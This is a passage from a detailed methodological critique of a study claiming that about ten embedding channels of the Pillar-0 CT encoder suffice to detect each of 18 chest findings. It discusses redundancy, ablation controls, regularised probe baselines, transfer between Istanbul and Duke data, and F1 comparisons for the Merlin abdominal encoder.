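In the example, the full probe scores about 0.59, while Pillar-0's actual full probe scores 0.793. If errors in the weights lowered the score as much as the formula predicts, the actual probe could reach 0.793 only if there were a good deal of signal outside the ten channels.

The signal outside the top ten channels would not have to be strong in any single channel. For 1,152 independent channels to reach an AUROC of 0.793 with the same 600 scans, |δ|² would have to be about 6.0 instead of 1.6. Spread evenly over the other 1,142 channels, the extra signal would be a difference of 0.06 in each, or an AUROC of about 0.52. Ranking channels individually would not distinguish these from noise, but together they would contain more information about the finding than the top ten.

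This can't be the whole explanation, because real channels are not independent. With |δ|² at 6.0 and 39,000 labelled scans, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.95 for all the channels together. The head trained on about that many scans reached 0.833, so the other channels cannot hold as much separate information as the formula assumes.

The gain from using ten channels instead of one also suggests that the ten largely repeat each other. The best channel has an AUROC of 0.752, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.96 if its values follow bell curves. If the other nine had AUROCs of 0.65 each and all ten were independent, an ideal weighting would reach about 0.91, but CCP-10 reaches 0.798. The square of d′ adds up over independent channels, and for CCP-10 it is about 1.5 times that of the best channel. This calculation is rough because it uses scores averaged over 18 findings, and CCP-10's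 mean-difference weights are not ideal.

Such overlap changes what the score of 0.793 implies. In the extreme case, all 1,152 channels would hold the same number for any given scan. One channel, ten channels and all of them would then have the same AUROC, because the full probe's errors would all fall on copies of one number and would not change the order of the scans. The channels outside the ten would carry plenty of signal, but none of it would be new. A full probe that does well is therefore evidence that other channels vary with the finding, but not that they add anything to what the ten already provide.

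Nooralahzadeh and colleagues say that each finding "lives in" about ten channels. If many other channels carry the same information, those ten channels are enough to read the finding but are not the only place to find it. Probes fitted to random sets of channels could test this directly.

The full probe could also avoid collapsing without any signal outside the ten channels. The formula assumes that every channel varies equally, but CCP doesn't rescale the channels, so those with a small spread get small weights and add little to the score. Each channel's contribution to the noise grows with the fourth power of its standard deviation. If the 1,142 uninformative channels in the example had half the standard deviation of the informative ten, the full probe would score 0.74 instead of 0.59. At a quarter of the standard deviation, it would score 0.80.

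Pillar-0's embedding joins outputs from three stages of the network, so the spread of channel values may well differ between parts. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues don't report the channels' standard deviations or correlations. Both are easy to calculate from the stored embeddings and would show how much of the 0.793 needs explaining.

Other channels probably also respond to many of the findings. Adding the channels ranked 11 to 50 raises the probe's score by 0.006, whereas adding forty uninformative channels of ordinary spread would have lowered it. But the gain is small, and the curve alone doesn't show whether these channels add new information or repeat what the first ten provide.

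### Other trained probes on Pillar-0

The trained head is better evidence of what the embedding contains, and others besides Nooralahzadeh and colleagues have fitted one. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on frozen Pillar-0 outputs to give a report-writing system a list of findings (*Enhancing Fine-Grained Spatial Grounding in 3D CT Report Generation via Discriminative Guidance*). Myronenko and colleagues give its mean AUROC as 0.861. Ko and colleagues fitted a head as a baseline for their own encoder.

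| Study | Training scans | Test scans | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | about 39,000 volumes | 1,564 volumes | 0.833 |
| Ko and colleagues | 23,475 volumes | 1,544 volumes | 0.849 |
| Wang, Dai and colleagues | CT-RATE's training studies, without about 800 that show only the head | 3,039 volumes | 0.861 |

All three scores are for the same encoder and the same 18 findings, but the test sets differ. A scanner can produce several volumes from one acquisition by reconstructing the data with different settings. CT-RATE's validation set has 3,039 volumes from only 1,564 studies of 1,304 patients. Testing on every volume counts some patients several times, with the same report and labels each time. The corrected list of 3,002 volumes leaves out 37 that don't show the chest, mostly head scans. Myronenko and colleagues warn against treating scores from these lists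 as interchangeable.

The same duplication affects the training sets. CT-RATE has 24,128 training studies, so a set of 39,000 volumes must include multiple reconstructions of some studies. Ko and colleagues' 23,475 volumes may therefore come from almost as many separate studies as the larger set.

The fitting also differed. Ko and colleagues gave rare and common classes equal weight and combined five copies of the probe, each trained from a different random start. Wang, Dai and colleagues also weighted the classes, and their training labels came from a language model that answered yes-or-no questions about each report. Any of these choices could account for differences of one or two hundredths.

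Even so, the trained probe scored above 0.833 in the other two studies, which makes the gap to CCP-10 look wider. CCP-10 misorders about 202 of every 1,000 positive-negative pairs. The probe from Nooralahzadeh and colleagues misorders 167, and the one from Ko and colleagues misorders 151 on nearly the same number of scans. A better linear probe on the same embedding may therefore avoid a quarter of CCP-10's ordering errors.

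Label errors do not seem to set the limit either, because Ko and colleagues reached 0.875 with the same kind of probe on their own encoder, which was trained on CT-RATE's training scans and reports. The average also depends on which findings are included. When they tested Pillar-0 on a broader set of 44 labels for the same hospital's scans, it scored 0.809 instead of 0.849.

F1 scores are much harder to compare across these studies. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report 0.790 for CCP-10, while the probe of Wang, Dai and colleagues has an F1 of 0.544 despite its higher AUROC. The CCP-10 score averages the F1 for scans with the finding and the F1 for scans without it, weighted by how common each group is. Absent findings are common and fairly easy to get right, so random guessing scores 0.566 by this measure. The probe's score is only the F1 for scans with the finding.

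CT-CLIP's published zero-shot F1 is 0.707, but Myronenko and colleagues got 0.398 from the same model using the stricter measure and a fixed threshold. Its AUROC barely changed, from 0.731 to 0.733. Precision may be more informative for a user of CCP-10. CCP-10's precision averages 0.405 across the findings, so about six in ten alarms are false. The trained head raises precision only to 0.431.

### A comparison on equal terms

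The trained head differs from CCP-10 in three ways: it uses all the channels, has far more labels, and learns its weights by optimisation. The published scores cover only three of the combinations of these factors needed to separate their effects.

| Method and number of labelled scans | Ten channels | All 1,152 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference probe, 600 | 0.798 | 0.793 |
| Trained probe, 600 | not reported | not reported |
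| Mean-difference probe, 39,000 | not reported | not reported |
| Trained head, 39,000 | not reported | 0.833 |

The most useful addition to the comparison would be a well-designed probe on all the channels, fitted to the same 600 scans. With more channels than scans, such a probe could fit the calibration labels perfectly and still do badly on new patients. Statisticians prevent this by penalising large weights, and they choose the strength of the penalty by holding out each part of the calibration data in turn. Since Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used 800 further scans to choose K, the probe on all the channels could fairly use those too.

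An *L2 penalty* is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. It shrinks the weights but keeps every channel, and it tends to share weight among redundant channels, which suits an embedding where many channels carry a little of the same information. In *Big, Bright, or Invisible*, Chevli, Brandt and colleagues (2026) used logistic regression with this penalty to compare ten frozen CT encoders, including Pillar-0. They split the 1,564 CT-RATE validation scans into five parts by patient, fitted each probe on four parts and tested it on the fifth. Each fit used about 1,250 scans, close to the 1,400 that CCP-10 used in all. Overall, this probe did better than zero-shot prompting and than copying the labels of the most similar scans. Pillar-0's score leveled off early as labels were added, which suggests that a probe may need far fewer than 39,000 scans to approach 0.833.

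An *L1 penalty* is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. A probe trained with this penalty is a natural comparison for CCP-10 because it also selects a short list of channels. But it selects them for how well they work together and can give them negative weights, so it can use channels that CCP's ranking leaves out. The number of channels would depend on the fit for each finding instead of being fixed at ten. The list would need careful interpretation, because when several channels are nearly identical, an L1 probe may keep any one of them and drop the rest.

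A *shrinkage discriminant* is the closest relative of the mean-difference probe. The ordinary linear discriminant uses the weights

w = S⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where μ⁺ − μ⁻ is the difference in averages, as before, and S is a table of how the channels vary together within each group. Multiplying by the inverse of S removes the noise that channels share and gives less weight to those that vary a lot. With 600 scans and 1,152 channels, S has no inverse, so statisticians mix it with a simpler table that treats the channels as independent and equally variable:

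S_λ = (1 − λ)S + λs²I

Here s² is the average variance of the channels, I is the identity matrix, and λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 1, the weights point in the same direction as those of the mean-difference probe. The full probe that scored 0.793 is therefore the λ = 1 case, which ignores all correlations between channels. If a smaller λ did better on the held-out calibration scans, the improvement would measure how much useful information the mean-difference method leaves unused.

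If the best of these probes, fitted to the same scans as CCP-10, also scored about 0.80, ten channels would match the full embedding with that many labels, and the gap to the trained head would come mainly from the number of scans. If it scored near 0.83, CCP-10 would have matched only a weak way of reading the full embedding. A second test would train a head on just the ten channels, using all 39,000 volumes. If that head stayed near 0.80 while the full head reached 0.833, the remaining channels would have to contain information about the findings that the ten lack.

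## Switching the ten channels off

The scores so far measure how well ten channels predict a finding, but not whether the other 1,142 can predict it without them. An *ablation* tests this more directly by setting the ten channels to zero and measuring how much worse a probe becomes. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran one and concluded that each finding's channels are "selectively necessary" for its score, but their results are much better evidence that the channels are selective than that they are necessary.

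### One finding's channels, 18 scores

They used the 1,564 test scans and the channel rankings from the calibration set. For emphysema, for example, they set only its ten channels to zero in every embedding and recalculated the AUROC for all 18 findings. The drops in AUROC form one row of a matrix, and repeating this for every finding gives 18 rows of 18 cells. The 18 cells on the diagonal show how zeroing a finding's channels affects that same finding, and the other 306 show the effects on other findings.

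The mean drop was 0.0060 on the diagonal, where the finding tested is the one whose channels were zeroed, and 0.00003 elsewhere. If the channels helped with every finding at once, for instance by reflecting how ill the patient is, zeroing them would have lowered the whole row.

The paper calls this a roughly twentyfold difference, but 0.0060 is 200 times 0.00003. Rounding can't explain the discrepancy, because the unrounded ratio would still be between 170 and 242. An off-diagonal mean of 0.0003 would give the published ratio, so the printed figure may have an extra zero. With either value, a finding's own channels matter much more to its score, on average, than another finding's channels.

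Side effects may be larger than the average suggests, because drops in some cells cancel rises in others. Over 306 cells, a mean drop of 0.00003 adds up to about 0.009. Arterial and coronary calcification share nine of their ten channels, so zeroing the channels of one should hurt the other almost as much. If that lowers the score by 0.006 in each direction, those two cells contribute 0.012, and the remaining 304 must average slightly below zero. Zeroing one finding's channels would then have improved the scores of some other findings. If the true mean is 0.0003, the total is 0.09 and this doesn't follow. An average of the absolute changes would show how large the side effects are.

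Nooralahzadeh and colleagues mention larger drops between related findings and attribute them to shared channels. That explanation fits the two calcifications. Their other examples pair emphysema with atelectasis and with lung opacity, but emphysema shares no channel with either in the published lists. In these pairs, zeroing one finding's ten channels can affect the other's score only if the other's probe also uses channels outside its own ten.

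### A drop of 0.006

According to the abstract, a finding's score "collapses" when its channels are switched off. A drop of 0.0060 means that the probe wrongly orders six more of every 1,000 positive-negative pairs. The abstract also says that ten channels "match" the full embedding, and those two scores differ by 0.005.

A real collapse would be easy to produce, but it would tell us nothing. With its ten channels at zero, CCP-10 gives every scan a score of zero. All the pairs tie, the AUROC is 0.5 and the mean drop is 0.298, about fifty times the reported one. The probe behind the matrix must therefore draw on other channels. It is most likely the mean-difference probe on all 1,152, since the paper says that the ablation needs no training. On that reading, the result fits beside the earlier scores like this:

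| Channels available to the mean-difference probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.500 |
| The finding's top ten | 0.798 |
| All 1,152 | 0.793 |
| The 1,142 outside the top ten | about 0.787 |

The ten channels are enough for a score near 0.80. The embedding without them scores nearly as high and keeps 98% of the full probe's margin over chance, so the channels are not necessary for that performance in the ordinary sense of the word.

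Switching off ten channels that do so well alone can have little effect if other channels carry much the same signal. The ranking doesn't account for this overlap because it measures each channel by itself, whereas the ablation measures only what the channels add to the rest.

An invented example comes surprisingly close to Pillar-0's scores. Suppose that 50 channels all rise by 1, on average, when a finding is present. Each has noise with variance 0.68 that all 50 share, perhaps from differences in body size, and noise with variance 0.40 of its own. Averaging n of these channels leaves the shared noise as it was and divides the rest by n, so the separation between the groups is

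d′ = 1 / √(0.68 + 0.40/n)

and the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), as before.

| Channels in the average | AUROC in the example | AUROC of Pillar-0's top channels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| 10 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| 50 | 0.803 | 0.804 |
| The 40 left after removing ten | 0.803 | – |

The first two rows agree by construction, because the two variances come from Pillar-0's scores for one and ten channels, so only the third row is a prediction. In the example, any ten of the 50 channels do as well as any other ten, and removing ten lowers the score by less than 0.001. The CCP ranking would still return ten channels, but which ten would depend on chance in the calibration scans.

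Pillar-0 can't match this example exactly. Removing its top ten channels lowers its score by 0.006, so they are probably somewhat better than the channels ranked below them. Other arrangements of signal and noise would also fit the three scores. But the example shows that a finding spread over many similar channels would produce the same rise from one channel to ten and the same levelling off afterwards.

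### Random subsets of a layer

A layer is *redundant* when many different sets of its channels provide the same information. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, measured this in networks trained on photographs. They picked channels at random from the last layer before the classifier, fitted a new linear probe to those channels alone, and compared its accuracy with that of a probe on the whole layer. They used five random picks for each subset size. Their measure of redundancy is the largest share of channels one can discard at random while probes on the remaining channels keep, on average, a given fraction of the whole-layer probe's accuracy.

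The table gives some of their results for a fraction of 90%. The four tasks are sets of photographs to classify.

| Network (channels in the layer) | CIFAR10, 10 classes | Pets, 37 classes | CIFAR100, 100 classes | Flowers, 102 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 (384) | 70% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50 (2,048) | 90% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| VGG16 (4,096) | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |

On CIFAR10, a random 10% of a ResNet50's channels (about 205 of 2,048) does nearly as well as the full set. On Flowers, it takes 80% (more than 1,600). The layer is the same in both cases, so its redundancy depends on the task. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more channels. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR100 and Flowers have almost the same number, yet the share of channels ResNet50 can lose differs greatly between them.

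These percentages are hard to apply to a CT encoder. Deciding whether an effusion is present involves only two classes, which suggests high redundancy. But a small hernia may differ from normal anatomy as subtly as one flower differs from another, which would suggest less redundancy.

The study also gives a reason to expect ten random channels to do worse than CCP's ten. Random subsets of about 20% of the layer or more did about as well as the same number of principal components, the combinations of channels that capture the most variation. Smaller subsets did worse than the components. Ten channels are 0.9% of Pillar-0's embedding, so which ten are chosen probably matters a good deal. The redundancy argument applies to larger sets, because a hundred or two hundred random channels might contain all the information in the published ten.

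Nanda and colleagues found less redundancy when they trained versions of ResNet50 with narrower final layers. When the final layer had only eight channels, the probe needed more than 90% of them. Where dropping channels did reduce accuracy, it did so mostly for a few classes. An average over 18 findings could likewise hide a drop concentrated in a few of them.

Takeshita and colleagues (2025) found similar redundancy in text embeddings. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, they tested six text encoders on 26 tasks. Deleting a random half of each embedding's dimensions lowered performance by less than 10%, and ten different random draws gave nearly the same result.

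They doubt that correlated channels are the reason. As they trained two encoders, the correlations between channels weakened, but half-length embeddings performed just as well relative to full ones as before. They then removed one channel at a time. In E5-large, an encoder with 1,024 channels, removing any one of 430 channels slightly improved classification. Their explanation is that a random half includes both helpful and harmful channels, whose effects largely cancel. However, every single removal left the average score between about 0.714 and 0.715, so the sign of any one channel's effect means little. Still, similar cancellation could help explain why Pillar-0's side effects average so close to zero.

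Classification seems to need only a small part of an embedding. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that two large text encoders lost very little classification performance when their embeddings were cut to eight numbers, 0.2% of the original length. Retrieval, which means finding the right document for a query, got steadily worse as embeddings became shorter. A linear probe for a finding performs classification, so its success with about ten numbers may be due as much to the task as to how the encoder stores findings.

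Redundancy doesn't require special training either. Some text encoders are trained to produce Matryoshka embeddings, whose first 64 or 128 numbers have to work by themselves. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026), in *To MRL or not to MRL*, trained five pairs of encoders that differed only in whether they had this training. The ordinary encoders almost always did better than the Matryoshka ones until about 80% of the embedding had been cut off, and the special training helped only with heavier cuts.

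All of this evidence concerns photographs and text, so we can't infer from it how redundant Pillar-0's embedding is. But it makes redundancy the natural first guess for why removing ten channels has so little effect.

### Judging the ranking apart from the classifier

A probe on a short list of channels combines a ranking that chose the channels with a classifier that uses them, and a good score could come from either. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that judging the two together can be badly misleading.

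They studied M-BERT, a multilingual language model that represents each word by 768 numbers at every layer. They wanted to know which of the 768 indicate grammatical properties such as tense, gender or number, and compared three ways of ranking them:

- by the size of the weights in a trained linear classifier
- by adding, one at a time, whichever number most helps a classifier that assumes bell curves
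- by the difference in average value between the groups, with no classifier at all

The last of these is closely related to CCP, which takes its weights from the same differences. Antverg and Belinkov also added the reverse of each ranking and a random one, making seven in total. They then gave the top-ranked numbers from each ranking to both the linear and the bell-curve classifier, for 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer.

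In almost half of the 156, the proper rankings beat the random one and the random one beat the reversed ones, as one would hope. In the others, one classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own supposedly best ranking. Sometimes the better one was the bell-curve classifier, helped by its tendency to memorise individual words, and sometimes it was the linear one, because the numbers did not follow bell curves and the bell-curve classifier failed. Anyone who had tested each ranking only with its own classifier would have mistaken the classifier's strengths for the ranking's.

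With the classifier held fixed, the ranked order still usually beat the random one. But when the lists were short, the linear classifier did better with the bell-curve method's ranking than with its own, so a ranking may not perform best with the classifier that produced it.

The main comparison in the CCP paper uses the same classifier, a mean-difference probe, for both the ten channels and all 1,152. But this classifier performs poorly with large numbers of noisy channels, as the earlier noise example showed, so almost any sensible short list would avoid that problem. A test of the ranking itself would compare lists of the same length, such as CCP's ten, ten random channels and the ten with the largest weights in the trained head, using both a mean-difference probe and a trained one. If CCP's list performed best with both, its advantage would come from the ranking.

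### What the zeroed channels feed into

Zeroing a channel tests only the steps that use it afterwards. In this experiment, the only such step is the probe, because the encoder has already processed the scan. The probe's score is a weighted sum of the channels, and the researchers calculated the weights themselves, so they could work out every cell of the matrix from those weights and the stored embeddings. The effect is "causal" in the narrow sense that the channels are added up to get the score, but the experiment shows nothing about how Pillar-0 recognises emphysema.

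Testing the encoder would mean changing numbers inside it and letting its later layers run, while testing a report generator would mean changing its input. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' own report generator fills in a template from CCP-10's decisions, so it depends on the ten channels by design. Setting a finding's channels to zero would give every scan the same score for that finding, and every report would make the same statement about it. Merlin's report generator would not be affected, because it doesn't use the pooled embedding.

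Antverg and Belinkov did run the stronger kind of test. They changed some of M-BERT's 768 numbers at one layer, ran the remaining layers, and checked which word the model predicted. In most cases, they could set about 400 of these numbers to zero at layer 2, or 200 to 300 at layers 7 and 12, without changing the error rate.

The model seems to use those numbers, because changing them in a different way had a large effect. Instead of zeroing the top-ranked numbers, the researchers moved them towards the average of the other group, for example from masculine towards feminine. Moving 50 numbers at layer 2 for Spanish gender made 49% of the predictions wrong, and 37% of all predictions were the right word in the wrong gender. Zeroing the same 50 numbers made 1% of the predictions wrong, and none of those errors were the right word in the wrong gender. The ranking by differences in averages usually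 did worse than the other two rankings for probing, but in most cases it was the best at finding numbers to change.

So zeroing can miss channels that a system uses. For a report generator that takes Pillar-0's embedding as input, a better experiment would take scans without an effusion and move their ten effusion channels towards the average for scans with one. If the reports then mentioned an effusion but otherwise stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the generator uses those channels to report effusions. If other statements changed too, the generator would be using the channels for more than effusions.

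### Controls for the ablation

The matrix needs something to compare its 0.0060 with. The obvious choice is ten random channels. Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, show what such a control looks like for encoders trained on pairs of photographs and captions. They suspected that the directions in which the embeddings vary least contain mostly noise. In one encoder they removed 164 such directions out of 768, and the share of photographs with the correct label among the top five guesses went from 91.2% to 91.1%. By itself, that might only mean that the embedding is redundant. So they also removed 164 directions at random, 500 times over, and accuracy fell to 89.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The difference between 91.1 and 89.3 is what makes the chosen directions special. (Losing a random fifth of the embedding cost only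 1.9 points, which is further evidence of redundancy.)

A test for Pillar-0 would be to zero a thousand random sets of ten channels for each finding and count how many lower the score as much as the published ten do. If hardly any did, the published ten would matter more to that finding than most channels do, although they would still not be necessary. If many sets lowered the score by about 0.006, the diagonal would show only that removing any ten channels does a little harm. The off-diagonal cells make this unlikely, since they contain the effects of 17 other lists on each finding. But those lists are not random, and 17 are too few to show how much the drop varies. The random channels should also have about the same spread of values as the published ones, because a channel that varies more has a larger effect on the score.

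Random sets can also test sufficiency if the probe is fitted to only ten random channels, as Nanda and colleagues did with larger subsets. An average AUROC near 0.55 would mean that most channels carry little information about a given finding and that choosing the right ones matters. If the average were 0.75, the information would be nearly everywhere in the embedding, and the ranking would add only about 0.05. Increasing the size of the random sets until they reach 0.798 would directly measure how redundant the embedding is.

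Removing the ten worst channels gives another comparison, but "worst" can mean two things for CCP. The channels at the very bottom of its ranking are informative, because their values fall when a finding is present. If removing them lowered performance as much as removing the top ten, the published lists would contain only half of the best channels. The uninformative channels are those with an AUROC near 0.5. They have small weights in a mean-difference probe, so zeroing them should change almost nothing. A trained head may use them to cancel noise, and a clear drop in its performance would show how much the ranking leaves out.

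Setting a channel to zero gives the same results in this matrix as setting it to its average, which researchers often prefer because they consider zero artificial. Any constant c in channel j adds the same amount, w_j c, to every scan's score, so the choice of c doesn't affect the order of the scans or the AUROC. It can affect yes-or-no decisions. In the invented probe with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and a threshold of 0.75, a scan with 0.5 in channel B scores 0.30 when channel A is set to zero, and the probe marks the finding as absent. With A at an average of 0.6, the scan scores 0.78 and the probe marks the finding as present. Zeroing A would turn practically every scan negative, because B would have to reach 1.25 to meet the threshold.

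The replacement value also matters for any system more complicated than a weighted sum. Pillar-0's embedding appears to keep each channel's highest value over all positions in the scan, so some channels may never come near zero in a real patient. A report generator given a zero there might fail because the input is unusual, even if it doesn't use the channel to detect the finding. If zeroing the channel did harm but replacing it with its average did not, the unusual input would be the more likely cause. Takeshita and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2025 experiments by deleting channels instead of replacing their values.

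The most important control is to refit the probe after removing the ten channels, but for a mean-difference probe the published experiment is already equivalent to this. Each weight depends only on its own channel's averages, so refitting would leave the weights of the other 1,142 channels unchanged, up to a common factor that doesn't affect the order of the scans. The refitted probe would therefore also score about 0.787.

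A trained head's weights depend on one another, so zeroing ten channels could upset the balance between them and cause a large drop in performance even if the other channels still carry the information. Training a new head on the other 1,142 channels would test this. If the new head also reached about 0.833, a weighted sum of those channels could supply everything the ten contribute. If it reached only 0.78, say, the ten would contribute something that a weighted sum of the others could not, which would give the claim of necessity some support.

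*Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026) reports a similar comparison in a model trained to concentrate certain features in 16 of its 3,072 dimensions. After that training, probes on the other 3,056 dimensions were 4 to 18 percentage points less accurate than probes on the whole layer had been before it. Unlike that model, Pillar-0 was not trained to move information into a few channels.

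One could also repeat the ablation for a given finding, each time ranking the remaining channels, fitting a probe to the top ten, and then removing them. If the second ten scored 0.79 and the third 0.78, the published list would be one of many that work. If the second ten scored only 0.65, the 0.787 that remains after the first ablation would have to come from many weak channels acting together, and the first ten would be the only short list that works.

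## The same probe at another hospital and on an abdominal encoder

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tested their method on scans from Duke and on Merlin, the abdominal encoder. They take the results as a sign that sparse channels are "a general property of frozen medical encoders".

Three things could carry over in such tests. The *recipe* carries over if ranking channels and subtracting averages also works on new data. The *fitted weights* carry over if a probe calibrated at one hospital works at another without refitting. The *channels* carry over if the ten chosen at one hospital are still a good choice at another, even if they need new weights. Only the recipe can carry over between encoders, because channel 570 of Pillar-0 has no counterpart in Merlin, whose embedding has only 512 channels.

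| Encoder | Probes fitted on | Tested on | Mean AUROC | Kept from an earlier setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar-0 | CT-RATE (Istanbul) | RadChest-CT (Duke) | 0.686 | recipe, channels, weights |
| Pillar-0 | RadChest-CT | CT-RATE | 0.726 | recipe, channels, weights |
| Merlin | Stanford abdominal CTs | other Stanford abdominal CTs | 0.839 | recipe |
| Merlin | CT-RATE | CT-RATE | 0.733 | recipe |
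| Merlin | CT-RATE | RadChest-CT | 0.605 | recipe, channels, weights |

### From Istanbul to Duke and back

All of Pillar-0's probes did worse at Duke, including zero-shot prompting, which uses no labels from Istanbul.

| Method on Pillar-0 | AUROC on RadChest-CT | Drop from CT-RATE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 0.634 | 0.048 |
| CCP-10 | 0.686 | 0.112 |
| Mean-difference probe, all channels | 0.683 | 0.110 |
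| Trained linear head | 0.713 | 0.120 |

The drop for zero-shot prompting must come from the Duke scans and labels being harder for this encoder. The methods fitted on CT-RATE lost more than twice as much, so some of what they learned probably applies only to CT-RATE. However, they also started further above chance, so the difference is smaller in relative terms. Zero-shot prompting lost 26% of its margin over chance, and CCP-10 lost 38%. The probe's performance fell by almost the same amount with ten channels as with all 1,152, so using fewer channels had little effect on its robustness.

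Measured from chance, CCP-10 retains 62% of its Istanbul AUROC at Duke. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report about 86%, but they measure from zero, and chance alone gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is 63% of CCP-10's score in Istanbul. The Istanbul and Duke averages may also cover different findings. Several systems that Myronenko and colleagues review use a mapping that matches Duke's labels to only 16 CT-RATE findings, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues don't list theirs.

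The opposite direction gives a cleaner comparison because the encoder and the test scans are the same. On CT-RATE's test scans, probes fitted at Duke scored 0.726 and probes fitted in Istanbul scored 0.798. The loss of 0.072 therefore comes from the calibration data, which differ in patients, scanners, labeling rules and perhaps the number of scans. The Duke probes still beat zero-shot prompting on these scans by 0.044, which is the best evidence in the study that the weights partly transfer. Each score also depends on how hard the target scans are, so the fact that 0.726 is higher than 0.686 doesn't show that Duke's probes transfer better than Istanbul's.

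Thresholds seem to transfer between hospitals less well than rankings. At Duke, CCP-10 has a higher AUROC than CT-CLIP's zero-shot prompting (0.686 against 0.629) but a lower F1 (0.622 against 0.637) and lower accuracy. A shift in scores between hospitals could cause this. If Duke's scanners raised every score by 0.1, the order of the scans and the AUROC would not change, but every scan that would have scored between 0.65 and 0.75 in Istanbul would cross a threshold of 0.75. CT-CLIP's figures come from its own paper, and its developers may have set thresholds differently, which could also contribute.

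The probes transferred from Duke to Istanbul have a published F1 of 0.462, which is below the weighted F1 of 0.566 that random guessing gets on CT-RATE. Either Duke's thresholds work very badly in Istanbul or the published table mixes two kinds of F1.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that a change of hospital "does not erase channel structure", but they don't publish the channels that a ranking on Duke scans selects. Even a completely different list would be hard to interpret if the embedding is redundant, because different channels could carry the same information. It would be more informative to compare the scores of three probes on the same held-out Duke scans: one with Istanbul's channels and weights, one with Istanbul's channels and weights refitted at Duke, and one with both chosen at Duke. Any improvement from refitting the weights would measure how much performance is lost by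 keeping the old weights, and any further improvement from a new ranking would measure how much is lost by keeping the old channels.

### Ten of Merlin's 512 channels

For the abdominal test, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues fitted the probes on the validation split of the Stanford dataset and tested them on its test split. Since both splits come from one hospital, the AUROC of 0.839 is evidence only that the method also works on an encoder with a different architecture. The calibration set may have been much larger than Pillar-0's 600 scans. Blankemeier and colleagues report 5,060 scans in the validation split, although each probe leaves out scans whose reports don't mention its finding.

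The central result on Pillar-0 was that ten channels do as well as all of them under the same simple method. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues give no score for Merlin's full 512 channels, so the abdominal test can't show whether that result holds for Merlin. Ten channels would match the full embedding if it scored 0.84, but would fall well short if it scored 0.90.

They reused K = 10 from Pillar-0 instead of tuning it to improve Merlin's score, but Merlin's curve might level off at three channels or at a hundred. "Full embedding" is also ambiguous for Merlin, so a complete test would include both its 2,048 pooled numbers and its 512-channel embedding. *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation* (2026) uses the pooled numbers as the main input for its probes and the embedding as a secondary one.

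Some abdominal findings are so rare that their individual scores are very imprecise. In *Anatomy Contextualized Adaptation of CT Foundation Models* (2026), the Merlin test set has 17 scans with an abdominal aortic aneurysm and 79 sampled scans without one. With these counts, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.07. The average over 30 findings is much more precise.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report the overlap between the channel lists for different groups of findings as a Jaccard index, the number of channels in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The index is close to zero between liver and lower-thorax findings, and 0.43 between pancreas or spleen findings and lower-thorax findings. Two lists of ten channels with six in common would give 0.43. They attribute the higher value to overlapping anatomy in the training scans, but the liver also lies directly below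 the lungs, so closeness in the scan can't be the whole explanation.

### A lead of 0.185 that may be closer to 0.02

The main comparison for Merlin uses F1 instead of AUROC. CCP-10 scores 0.832, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compare this with two scores from the Merlin paper, 0.647 for zero-shot prompting and 0.641 for a supervised model.

The 0.647 comes from another hospital. Blankemeier and colleagues measured an average zero-shot F1 of 0.741 on 5,137 Stanford scans and 0.647 on 7,000 external ones. The external set appears to be the out-of-state site they describe in more detail, where 98% of the scans had slices thicker than 3 mm, while nearly all the Stanford scans had thinner ones. Radiologists at the external site also worded negative findings in varied ways, whereas Stanford's used a standard template. CCP-10 was tested without any of these changes, so it should be compared with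 0.741. Elsewhere in their paper, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues themselves cite the fall from 0.741 to 0.647 as an effect of changing hospitals.

The two papers also appear to calculate F1 differently. Blankemeier and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative scans for each finding. On such a test, calling every scan positive gives an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than Merlin's external score. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues say their classification metrics follow the CT-CLIP protocol, which uses a weighted F1 that also counts scans without the finding.

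If scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.839 corresponds to catching about 76% of positive scans and correctly clearing about 76% of negative ones.

| Way of calculating F1 | Score |
|---|---|
| Positive scans only, equal numbers of positives and negatives | 0.76 |
| Weighted over both groups, 10% of scans positive | 0.80 |
| Positive scans only, 10% of scans positive | 0.39 |

By Merlin's measure, CCP-10 would score roughly 0.76, and its lead over zero-shot prompting would shrink from 0.185 to about 0.02. This estimate is rough because it treats an average over 30 findings as a single finding. CCP-10 also sets its thresholds on labelled scans, while zero-shot prompting has no threshold fitted to each finding.

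The supervised score of 0.641 does come from Stanford, but it is a weak baseline. Blankemeier and colleagues trained linear probes on 15,331 scans, and these did worse than their zero-shot prompting. Zero-shot prompting is close to a weighted sum of channels, so a well-fitted probe on the same channels should match it. They trained the probes for ten passes through the training data at a learning rate of 0.00001, which may not have been enough for the weights to converge. A penalised probe on the 512 channels, fitted to CCP-10's calibration scans, would be a better baseline.

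### Do the channels themselves matter in Merlin?

Merlin's 512 channels are a direct output of contrastive training, which does not specifically encourage findings to align with individual channels. The score of 0.839 can still provide some evidence about whether they do.

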